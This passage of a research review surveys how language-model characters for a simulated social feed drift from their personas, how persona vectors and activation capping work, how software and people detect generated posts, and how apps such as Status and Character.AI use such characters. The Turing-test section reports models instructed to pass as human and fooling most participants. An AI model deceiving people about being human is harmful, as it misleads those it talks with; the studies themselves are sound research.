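Two off-the-shelf models did almost as well with a shortened arc as with the full one. The shortened arc gave only the name of each axis and a label for the current phase, and was about a fortieth as long. Another character's arc in the same format didn't produce the same gain, so the improvement depended on the arc's content.

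One reason for caution is that the same process produced both the arcs and the reference answers, so a model that sees the arc may get a hint about how the answer key describes the character, as well as information about the character. Human annotators approved the arcs in the main experiment, so the arcs are defensible readings, though not the only ones. The judge is a smaller concern, since three annotators found 87% of its verdicts plausible in a sample of 70 probes. When they rescored 50 answers, their average correlated with the judge's scores at 0.96, but they started from the judge's verdicts, which probably brought their scores closer to the judge's.

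### Characters that rewrite themselves

Unlike a novel, a feed has no fixed order of events, so somebody has to update a character's arc as players act. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lets the characters do this themselves. It simulates 25 agents (characters that a model controls) in a desert with too little water, with personas ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each agent has a fixed original profile and a current one that it can edit, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. As in *Generative Agents*, reflection begins when the importance ratings of new memories reach a threshold. The model then receives both profiles and some important memories, and either revises the current profile or leaves it unchanged.

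With thresholds of 40, 80 and 150, the agents made 5, 2 and 1 revisions respectively over 40 time steps. The first revisions came later as the threshold rose, at steps 18.6, 27 and 35 on average. This mostly confirms that the mechanism works, since a higher threshold gives agents fewer chances to revise.

In a separate pilot with nine longer runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, with 27, was about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another agent, a self-interested character called Hale, revised its identity five times in one run without completing a trade.

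Ng and colleagues warn against concluding that hardship taught these characters something. They used one model and few runs, and they had no control condition without personas, so the scruples could come from the model's training to be helpful and harmless. Showing the model the two profiles side by side may also imply that some change is expected. The self-deception category comes from a later review that nobody has independently repeated, and a new line in a profile doesn't show that the agent behaves differently.

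It would probably be safer to let characters in a feed revise only some parts of their profiles. A character written as a smuggler, for example, won't be much use in that role if she keeps resolving to be more honest with herself.

### Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a change that nothing in the story calls for. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measure it by asking a character about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals during it. They turn the answers into embeddings and calculate:

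drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

An unchanged answer has a drift score of 0. The score rises if Bridie worries about her claim at the start and about Len's health twenty posts later. A reader can't tell from the score whether she has lost her persona or has just heard that Len is ill.

In some conversations, one speaker gradually takes over the other's role, which researchers call echoing. In SPASM, one model plays a person looking for help and another plays the listener, but the first may end up giving the advice. This probably happens partly because of how the conversation history is labeled. Chat models use a history in which every line is labeled as either the user's or the assistant's. When two models talk to each other, each line is the assistant's for one model and the user's for the other. Luo and Laban store each line under its speaker's name, then relabel the history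 before every turn to mark which lines are the responding model's own.

Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of sampled conversations with the usual method, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabelling. Drift fell by much less, between 0.006 and 0.042 on the scale above, and one of the nine reductions was too small to distinguish from chance. Echoing could occur in an argument between Bridie and Len, and relabelling takes almost no extra work.

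The automated judge in this study both under-reported and over-reported echoing. For one pair of models, it reported echoing in 4% of conversations, while people found it in 12%. After relabelling, it still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, although people found no echoing in any of them. A judge like this can detect a fall from 82%, but it can't confirm that echoing has stopped.

Other studies have found drift in many models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models and found that each model's characters came to resemble that model without a persona, especially when they also had a task to complete.

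In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four recent models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without any reminder of the persona, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 in 28 turns. The judges agreed closely with one another, but a clinician might rate the symptoms differently.

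Drift can also set in early and then stop. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) questioned programming assistants at several points in long coding sessions. An assistant that denied having preferences in a fresh chat might name its favourite programming language partway through a session. Of 23 models, 17 moved at least 0.3 points from their usual manner on a scale from 0 to 3, often by the first measurement. Judges agreed only moderately on the scores (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but simple counts of features such as hedging phrases showed the same shift.

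### Sudden reversion to the assistant

A persona can also disappear suddenly. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received regular automated check-in messages. The agent had answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive check-ins had worn the persona away, but the failure never recurred in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in place, including an exact replay of the incident.

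The real cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent the persona when a session began but not when it resumed. After resuming, the model still had the whole conversation in which it had played Paul, but not the instruction to play him. In tests that reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the software sent the persona every time. A single check-in was enough to cause failure. But after a rich conversation with a person, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions even without the instruction, so conversation can preserve a persona for at least a while.

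Users may not notice when an agent loses its persona. Some agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of them who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona. The study covers one model and one software setup, and direct questions about identity are an imperfect test of who a character is.

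This problem shouldn't arise in a feed where the prompt for every post includes the character's background, as in MOSAIC. It is more likely when a player leaves a private chat and resumes it later.

### What happens inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Some character traits correspond to particular directions in the space of these numbers. Runjin Chen and colleagues named such directions persona vectors in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find them. For rudeness, researchers have the model answer the same questions rudely and politely, discard the answers that don't show the trait or don't make sense, and subtract one average from the other:

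v = average activations for rude answers − average activations for polite answers

If there were only two numbers instead of thousands, a rude average of (3, 1) and a polite average of (1, 1) would make v equal (2, 0), so only the first number would track rudeness. To measure the rudeness of a new answer, researchers calculate how far its activations extend in the direction of v. They can also make the model ruder by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it writes, or more polite by subtracting one. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) checks these measurements against the model's behavior, such as how much money it shares in an economic game.

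Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for vectors representing four traits at different stages in the training of OLMo-3, a model whose intermediate versions are public. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the main training on text, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model. Humour developed much more slowly than evil. The result fits the view of Marks and colleagues that a model learns to represent characters before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

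In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and found that the main variation in their activations ran from roles such as consultant and reviewer to roles such as bard, ghost and hermit. They defined the assistant axis as a model's average activations when it behaves normally minus its average activations across the roles. Pushing a model's activations slightly away from the assistant along this axis made it play roles more fully. One model, told to be an economist, normally introduced itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after a push it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes tended to produce mystical or theatrical prose, whatever the role.

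When the models talked as themselves, they stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when talking with emotionally vulnerable users or discussing the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis well, but barely predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This suggests that drift depends heavily on what the user has just written, not only on how long the conversation has lasted.

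These findings suggest that fictional characters may become inconsistent because the persona's influence weakens and the model returns to its default assistant character. Consistent with this, Fraile Navarro's agents reverted to calling themselves Claude. But Lu and colleagues tracked the assistant, not fictional characters, through long conversations, so the explanation still needs a direct test. Leins and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. The persona may receive less of the model's attention as the conversation grows, and training to be agreeable may pull characters towards socially desirable behaviour.

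### How much the remedies helped

Lu and colleagues steadied the assistant with a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for the position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the assistant axis (scaled to length 1), and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 in the assistant's direction. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. In two models, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned harmful roles, without lowering performance on tests of ability. Capping along this axis would be wrong for Bridie because it would make her more like an assistant. A developer would need a separate direction for her own traits and access to the model's activations.

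Prompts are a more practical remedy for most feeds. Leins and colleagues compared five kinds of correction in 1,200 conversations, some of which had no correction. The last column of the table shows how much each kind slowed the decline in symptoms once corrections began.

| Correction | Average score at first and last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
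| Two-sentence reminder, at fixed times | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after detecting drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona again, at fixed times | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona again, after detecting drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instructions, after detecting drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

To produce the specific instructions, a monitor model compared the student's latest symptoms with the first ratings and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. For Bridie, it might write that she has become too quick to apologize and hasn't mentioned her mother's ovens for some time. Sending corrections only after drift appeared worked no better than sending them on a schedule, perhaps because the character had already gone wrong by then.

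Even with the best method, the average score fell by almost eight points. Most of the loss came before the first correction could take effect, so corrections in a feed should probably start early. The 87% may also be somewhat inflated, because the monitor saw the student's scores on the same 18 questions that the judges used to measure success and could coach the character on them. Leins and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory and want to test its components separately.

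In the coding sessions, one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected style restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. Ding and colleagues also tried placebo messages, and the results suggest that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself.

Further training can improve how well characters follow an arc. Song and colleagues used it to raise Qwen3-32B's score from 50 to 68, although the last stage of training rewarded much the same qualities that the benchmark measures.

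### Consistency at the price of caricature

Exaggerating a character is the easiest way to keep it recognizable. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had the models complete a Big Five personality questionnaire. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure how faithfully each model followed the assigned trait levels. They also measured the gap in scores between characters assigned high and low levels of a trait, relative to the typical spread within each group.

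Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6. Qwen3-32B had the largest gap of these, 13.7, with a correlation of 0.94. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, but those groups weren't chosen for their personalities. A fairer comparison is the gap between the most and least extraverted thirds of a population, which is about 4 if extraversion follows a bell curve. The faithful models therefore still exaggerated considerably.

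A less faithful model isn't necessarily more lifelike. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, had a correlation of only 0.41, and its answers came close to just 6% of those from a sample of 2,058 people. Training on characters from literature didn't help either. One version of Llama trained this way chose the middle option for 84% of its answers. Most of the models tested were fairly small, and they did not include the leading general-purpose models, which may do better.

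Repetition can also raise consistency scores. When the characters introduced themselves three times each, Qwen3-4B's introductions were the most consistent, but they followed a rigid template. Across all the models, 89% of introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, while only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. Introductions like these would tend to identify Bridie as a woman from somewhere by the sea but omit that she is a 61-year-old tradeswoman.

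Models can also rely on stereotypes as a shortcut. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models often described Black personas in terms of resilience and strength, associated Middle Eastern personas with religion, and focused on gender identity in nonbinary personas. *PERSONAWEAVER* (2026), which presents a method for generating more varied characters, cites similar findings from as early as 2023. Critics later raised the problem with Liv, a character Meta presented as a Black mother. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, interview-style prompts produced fewer stereotypes and more varied characters.

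## Comparisons of generated posts and profiles with real ones

A character can follow its profile exactly and still post in a way that no one does on a real social network. Researchers can compare generated posts with real ones by measuring whether they differ or by testing whether readers notice a difference.

### Differences that software can measure

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had a model reply to X posts as particular users would. The posts came from political discussions in German and English in the first half of 2023. For each user, the prompt contained three posts with the user's replies and a fourth post to answer. The researchers tested Qwen3 8B, a small open model, first with the prompt alone and then after fine-tuning it (training it further) on 5,000 similar examples in each language. For each language, they compared 1,000 replies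 from each version with the users' real replies.

The prompted model used conjunctions differently from people, which suggests its sentences were more complicated. Its replies also covered a wider range of topics and expressed positive emotions more often. Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to human ones on every group of measures. The largest change was in how the replies were distributed across clusters of similar meaning. Similarity to the human replies on this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English.

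The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to label each reply as human, prompted or fine-tuned. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the replies in a category and rarely puts others there by mistake. Guessing would score about 0.33. The best classifier averaged 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English. It did better on prompted replies (0.83 and 0.80) than on human ones (0.67 and 0.65). A much simpler classifier, which used only the words in each reply and not their order, did nearly as well on the prompted replies.

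Other models show similar differences. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models by having them write one-sentence replies in the style of users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each prompt included a description of the user's interests and manner of writing. For every model on every platform, a classifier could tell the generated replies from human ones at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful clues included toxicity and words expressing affection, optimism and other positive emotions.

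Chat-trained versions of the models were easier to detect than versions without chat training, probably in part because developers train assistants to be polite. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more humanlike than much smaller ones, and persona descriptions made little difference. Samples of a user's own writing brought the replies closer to human style, but the classifier was still right about 75% to 85% of the time on the most humanlike models. Those replies were also less similar in meaning to what the user had really said. Most of the models in these two studies are small, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's leading systems.

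### Predicting what one person would write

A generated reply can resemble human writing without resembling what a particular person would write. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested this with comments by 650 users in each of three languages. The English and German comments came from X and the Luxembourgish ones from a news site. The researchers had three models with 8 billion parameters predict each user's latest comment. In some versions, they gave the models a biography that a larger model had inferred from the user's earlier comments, and in others up to 29 of the comments themselves.

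The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 in English. Distance in meaning is calculated from embeddings, and a lower number means a closer match.

| Information about the user | Length relative to the real comment | Distance in meaning | Distance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.9 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Past comments | 1.1 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.1 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

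The biography contained some information about the user's opinions but none about how short comments on X usually are. Because the biography was much like a character profile, the result suggests that characters in a feed built from profiles alone will write overly long posts unless the prompt also limits post length.

The last column shows that a fine-tuned model given no information about the user did almost as well as one given all of it. During fine-tuning, the model therefore learned mostly how people on X reply, and only a little about the individual user.

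The distance measure also has faults. One user responded "LOL" to the news that July was the hottest month on record. The fine-tuned model's response, "LOL the Moon???", scored better than the original model's more sensible joke about the land of make-believe. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user sympathized, but the fine-tuned model replied that the person should be grateful to have a job.

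In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning improved the form of the comments but made their content worse. The model Ministral's comments went from three times the right length to almost exactly the right length, while their distance from the real comments rose from 0.583 to 0.597.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers also found large differences between languages. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate politicians' posts and ordinary users' replies on X. They measured shared words and phrases with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score for English replies from 0.019 to 0.239, but raised the German score only from 0.005 to 0.021. They argue that anyone who simulates a social network should first measure how well its parts match real behaviour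 in the same language and setting, and report the mismatch with the results.

Even the English score may be too high. In the 2026 test, which kept the test users out of the training data, larger models reached at most 0.083 in English. The two studies selected users differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to take the warning seriously. The warning applies mainly to social scientists who want to draw conclusions about real people.

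### Why a feed can look wrong when its posts don't

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) generated a network of accounts arguing about a fictitious song contest. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 77,037 tweets for 45,745 accounts. The researchers compared these with averages from an earlier analysis of about 200 million X users.

| Average per post | Generated accounts | Human accounts |
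|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other accounts | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Swear words | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 3.10 |

The 77,037 generated posts contained practically no swear words. At the human rate, they would have contained about 6,000. Most human posts don't contain a swear word either, so the absence of one doesn't show that a particular post was generated.

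Some of the other differences are less convincing. The generated posts probably had so many hashtags because the prompts asked for them. Thousands of a singer's fans are also unlikely to have used almost no positive words, so that low count may be partly due to the counting method. Ng and Carley used one model and call their work preliminary.

The interactions also formed an unusual pattern, a star shape with separate clusters, because the software mostly connected accounts within the same community or with the same message. Communities in the real network overlapped much more, a difference that can't be seen in any single post.

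Small clues in single posts also add up across an account. Suppose a program correctly classifies 75% of single posts as real or generated. If its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over nine posts from one account will classify the account correctly 95% of the time, and a vote over 25 posts will do so 99.7% of the time. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because the program would repeatedly misclassify posts by a real person who writes stiffly.

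*Simulating conversations on social media with generative agent-based models* (2025) describes a system that decides who will talk to whom and which side each participant will take, then has a model write the text. The generated conversations matched human ones on several measures of style but differed in how predictable the wording was. This difference, too, is easy to miss in one post, though people who read whole threads can sometimes sense such problems, as they did with the simulated Japanese forums.

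### Whether readers can tell

The best-known early experiments used profile texts. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked 4,600 people to judge whether self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites were real or AI-generated. The generated ones came from models that predate ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Neither paying them for correct answers nor giving them immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

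Participants tended to make the same mistakes, so they weren't just guessing. Many took grammatical errors and long words as signs of AI, although both were more common in the human texts. They also took first-person writing and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither distinguished human texts from generated ones. When the researchers selected generated texts that fitted these expectations, participants judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the texts written by people.

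In a separate task, other people marked texts that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without having to decide who had written them. Predictions of the source based only on these marks were correct 58.8% of the time, which is still poor but better than the participants who judged the source directly.

People do somewhat better when they can compare whole discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit threads and told them that one thread in each pair was generated. Both threads had the same structure and usernames, and about the same word counts. Participants picked the human thread 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o wrote the other one and 56% when Llama 3 70B did. The models had instructions to behave like Reddit users but no individual personas.

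Longer threads were not reliably easier to judge. Among the most successful participants, most mentioned style, such as excessive formality or politeness, and about half mentioned content, such as users agreeing with one another too readily. People can therefore notice some of the differences that Pagan and colleagues found with software.

Posts from newer models aren't necessarily harder to recognize as AI-altered. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. Participants recognized 48.9% of Claude's posts as AI-altered and 37.2% of Gemma's. Telling the models not to sound like AI did not make their posts harder to recognize.

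Participants in this study also tended to assume that a person had written the posts. Excluding "don't know" answers, they labeled half of the altered posts and a quarter of the human ones as AI, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Wholly generated posts might be easier to recognize, since an altered post may keep much of what its human author wrote.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies of text and other media, found that 17 explicitly reported a lack of confidence that people could beat chance at recognizing AI-generated content. It also describes an experiment with chat conversations in which accuracy was 85% among participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% among those who didn't. Most recognition experiments tell people what to look for, which is a serious limitation because someone scrolling through an ordinary feed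 has no such warning. Reddit users have failed to notice AI comments on a live forum.

### How a persona changes the result

A conversation should be a harder test for a model than a post, because people can ask the model questions. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), each participant exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, played 1,023 games.

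Every language model received an instruction to convince the participant that it was human, along with recent news and information about the game. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | Judged human without the persona | Judged human with the persona |
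|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | Not applicable |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona, participants picked it as the human over the real person almost three times out of four. The versions with and without the persona were both told to pass as human, so the difference in their results must come from the description of whom to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models succeeded partly by making mistakes as a person would.

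Participants compared each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write. Some even chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. GPT-4.5 played a slangy, slightly awkward teenager, which fits the popular idea of a person very well, and the human players had no such character to play. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 behaves more like a human than humans do.

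Most participants made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and few tested knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because models are trained on so much text about them. Participants who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were no more accurate than others.

In a later experiment, Jones and Bergen extended the conversations from 5 minutes to 15. Participants judged GPT-5 to be human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, both with the persona, so they still did no better than chance. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the lower figure for GPT-5 could be due to the different model as well as the extra time. These conversations were between strangers who would never talk again, whereas a character on a feed may have to stay consistent for months.

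### Profile pictures

People are about as bad at recognizing generated pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from images made with Midjourney, including portraits. They were right 54% of the time on average and improved little with practice.

A generated face may even make a profile more convincing. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people rated generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones, and judged some generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real ones. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites a study in which three kinds of training improved people's accuracy in judging faces from StyleGAN, an earlier image generator.

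*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that leading models that can process images now recognize AI-generated portraits better than young adults do, but are still worse at judging how confident they should be.

### Why software and readers disagree

These results are compatible because software and readers use different clues. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) compared ways of drawing the next word from a model's probabilities. Some methods exclude unlikely words, as SocialForge's settings do. This makes strange sentences less common, so people find the text more convincing, but it also makes likely words too frequent, which software can detect. People are better at noticing contradictions, according to *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated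 Text* (2020), a survey of early detection research.

This may explain why personas had such different effects in the two kinds of test. Describing a user did little to fool a classifier in Pagan and colleagues' study, while describing a character doubled GPT-4.5's success at fooling people in Jones and Bergen's. The models and tasks differed, but a persona mainly changes things that readers pay attention to, such as slang, attitude and gaps in knowledge, and can leave overall word frequencies much as they were.

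Software can also fail badly on unfamiliar text. The classifiers that did well had been trained on the same kind of text they were judging, and according to the 2020 survey, detectors often work poorly on text generated by methods they haven't encountered. When Ng and Carley ran an existing bot detector on their song-contest accounts, the accounts' average score for resembling bots was only 0.36, even though every account was generated. If Bridie lost her shop to a flood in one post and to a fire in the next, a careful reader would probably notice before a word-counting program did.

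## What is known from apps where users know the feed is fiction

Status players know that the game generates the accounts on their feeds, so the accounts only have to be fun to play with. It hardly matters whether players could tell the accounts' posts from human ones. Most public information about such apps comes from their makers, people who have tried them, and one large study of the characters that users create.

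### How a game of Status works

WishRoll, a company of about six people, released Status to the public in February 2025. Its co-founder and chief executive, Fai Nur, explains the game in *That's the beauty of the LLM*. A new player picks a first follower, often from a series like Harry Potter or Star Wars, and decides who to be, which in a Star Wars universe might be a Jedi. The game builds a Twitter-like feed around her and writes her first post to show her how it works.

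Characters from the franchise react to her posts, and so do minor background accounts that talk about her. Mock news outlets also report on her, including one like the celebrity site TMZ and another like the sports channel ESPN. *Cutting AI costs by >95%, scaling to 500K+ DAUs*, a case study by Inworld, which supplies some of the game's AI software, gives the example of a player who chooses to be Snow White. The game creates accounts for the seven dwarfs, the stepmother, Prince Charming and some villagers. It uses separate prompts for the characters' posts, the random posts and the news.

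Each post also changes the player's follower count and scores for humour and "aura". In ScreensDesign's *App Showcase*, a walkthrough of the game's screens, a player posts as Taylor Swift and immediately gets a burst of comments and new scores. A setting called the Madness Scale makes the world more realistic or more absurd. The game has no end, so players can try for a billion followers or chat with a handful.

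Actions use energy, and Nur estimates that a day's supply lasts about an hour. After that, the player can wait until the next day, refer a friend or pay. The App Store listing for WishRoll's *status* offers 10 actions a day for $1.49 and 50 for $6.99. According to ScreensDesign, paying subscribers can also set the chemistry of a relationship and have characters message them first. A character may therefore seem eager to talk because the player paid for that feature.

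### Why generated chatter suits a feed

The game designer V Buckenham argues in *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology* that Status works because people already expect most posts on Twitter to be nonsense. A feed feels alive when new messages keep appearing, each one different. Language models can produce any number of these, and it doesn't matter much if few are interesting.

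A bad reply from the model also does less harm in Status because the player slowly accumulates points. In some other games with model-played characters, the player advances by talking the model into triggering a particular event, so a bad reply can spoil the game. Buckenham suspects that a model judges how impressive each Status post is, but thinks the game would still work if the scores were random.

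Inworld's account suggests that players care more about the writing than this implies. When WishRoll first tried models cheap enough to run at scale, engagement fell by 78%. Nur complained that the posts sounded like a "Facebook mom", while players wanted current slang. Inworld was selling the solution to this problem and doesn't define engagement, so the exact figure is weak evidence. But Buckenham could be right that players skim the posts and wrong about how little the writing matters, since even someone skimming can notice when every post sounds like a parent wrote it.

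The feed's weakness is that it has few firm facts. Buckenham played a hamster who liked sunflower seeds in the world of the manga *Chainsaw Man*, and most of the posts were variations on those two ideas. Other facts came and went. If Pellow Quay worked this way, Bridie's job might change within days and none of her neighbours would object. That is tolerable in gossip, but it would ruin a murder mystery or a council election.

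The player also had to supply the new ideas. Nur says she prefers a feed to an ordinary chatbot because a chatbot conversation stalls unless the user is creative enough to keep it going. Buckenham's experience suggests that a feed only partly solves this problem, because the characters post without waiting for the player but mostly post about what she has already given them.

### Who plays, and for how long

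In March 2025, about a month after the launch, Nur reported that Status had grown from 6,000 testers to 500,000 daily users and more than a million registered users. The players were overwhelmingly girls aged 13 to 18. They played for over an hour and a half a day on average (1 hour and 36 minutes, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How Status created a million-user AI social simulation in a month*). These are the company's own figures, from a period when nearly everyone was new to the game. Inworld repeated the figures for daily users and playing time in a June 2026 press release, which labels customer figures as self-reported and does not date them.

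The average playing time is longer than the hour that Nur says a day's energy usually lasts. Players may spend the extra time reading, or they may earn or buy more energy. WishRoll makes money when players buy energy to keep playing.

None of this shows whether the game is good or bad for anyone. A girl who plays for 96 minutes may be giving up TikTok, homework or sleep, and the effect would depend on which. Many users tell Nur they prefer Status to real social media, but most people who talk to a game's founder like the game. The store listing's average of 4.6 out of 5, from 144,000 ratings, has a similar bias because players who lose interest often leave without rating the game. A better test would randomly assign some volunteers to play for a couple of months and others not to play, then compare the two groups' sleep and friendships.

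### Butterflies, SocialAI and Character.AI's Feed

Butterflies AI, founded in 2024 by the former Snap engineering manager Vu Tran, looks more like Instagram. Users create characters, which then post pictures and comment on one another's posts by themselves. *thinking about thailand* describes a trial in early 2025 with a board-game piece looking for players, a hole and an imaginary fruit. The posts became more repetitive as they accumulated, and after a few weeks the researcher opened the app mostly when it sent a notification. Another user, Jay Springett, had created a cyberpunk mob boss, which probably gives a model more material than a fruit does, and the character's story grew more complex over several months.

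On SocialAI, which Michael Sayman launched in 2024, the user posts a thought and many AI-generated accounts reply with feedback and advice. The app is not much like a game. Mind Matters' *AI-Generated Social Media?* reports that Sayman wanted it to help people feel heard.

Character.AI added its Feed in August 2025. Its users see characters that other people have made, which SocialAI users do not. ETCentric reports that the company contrasted its "remix playground" with passive scrolling, and Tom's Guide's *Character.AI just launched an AI-powered social feed* compares the feed to a mixture of TikTok and ChatGPT.

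Character.AI is now bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, October 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). A would-be buyer has bid $10 million for the app and the records of users' conversations, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

### What people create on Character.AI

The best evidence about what users want from generated characters comes from Lee and Joseph's *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (2026). Between July 2024 and January 2025, they collected the public pages of about 1.2 million users and 3 million characters. They started with the creators featured on the homepage, then added the accounts those creators followed, and so on, taking at most five characters from each creator.

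The analysis covered 2,135,118 greetings in English. A greeting is a character's opening message, which sets the scene for the user and the model. It is often most of what a creator has written, since only a third of the characters had a long description and only 4% had a full definition.

To identify characters from existing fiction or celebrity culture, Lee and Joseph used software to pick out the names in each greeting, then used language models to match groups of names to fandoms. By a strict count, 25.5% of the characters belonged to a fandom. A looser count gave 53.8%, but it would include some characters who share only a first name with someone famous. Anime and other animated series accounted for 39% of the interactions with fandom characters, and video games for 17%.

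Over 80% of all interactions were with just 1.6% of the characters. The most popular character, Scaramouche from the game *Genshin Impact*, had 457 million interactions. Several others in the top ten were stock figures, including Alice the Bully (259 million), a billionaire CEO (215 million) and a psychologist (197 million).

The researchers then removed the names and used software to group the greetings by theme. The most popular kind of romance was a shy crush at school. In many other greetings, the user is married off to a prince or a mafia boss, or has a boyfriend, who may be supportive, jealous or abusive. One group was about boyfriends who would rather play video games. In some greetings, the user is a transgender person coming out, or an autistic person whose partner comforts them during a meltdown. The groups are approximate. When people saw a greeting with four possible themes and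 a "none" option, they chose the software's theme 69% of the time. Random guessing would have matched it 20% of the time.

Two annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared the user's role with those of the other characters. Each read 300 greetings.

| The user's role, compared with the other characters | More | Less | Same or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 16.8% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
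| Feminine | 33.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |

A separate analysis of the words describing users and other characters gave similar results. Lee and Joseph worry that such greetings reinforce gender roles, but they also note that the stories closely resemble ordinary romance fiction, whose readers have long enjoyed difficult male characters.

The study covers only the opening messages of public characters, and it probably overrepresents characters from popular creators. Users can take the story in a different direction from the opening message, for example by robbing the mafia boss. Lee and Joseph say they examined how people create characters, not how people use them, so their results can't show how the conversations affect people.

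### A social world with one person at its centre

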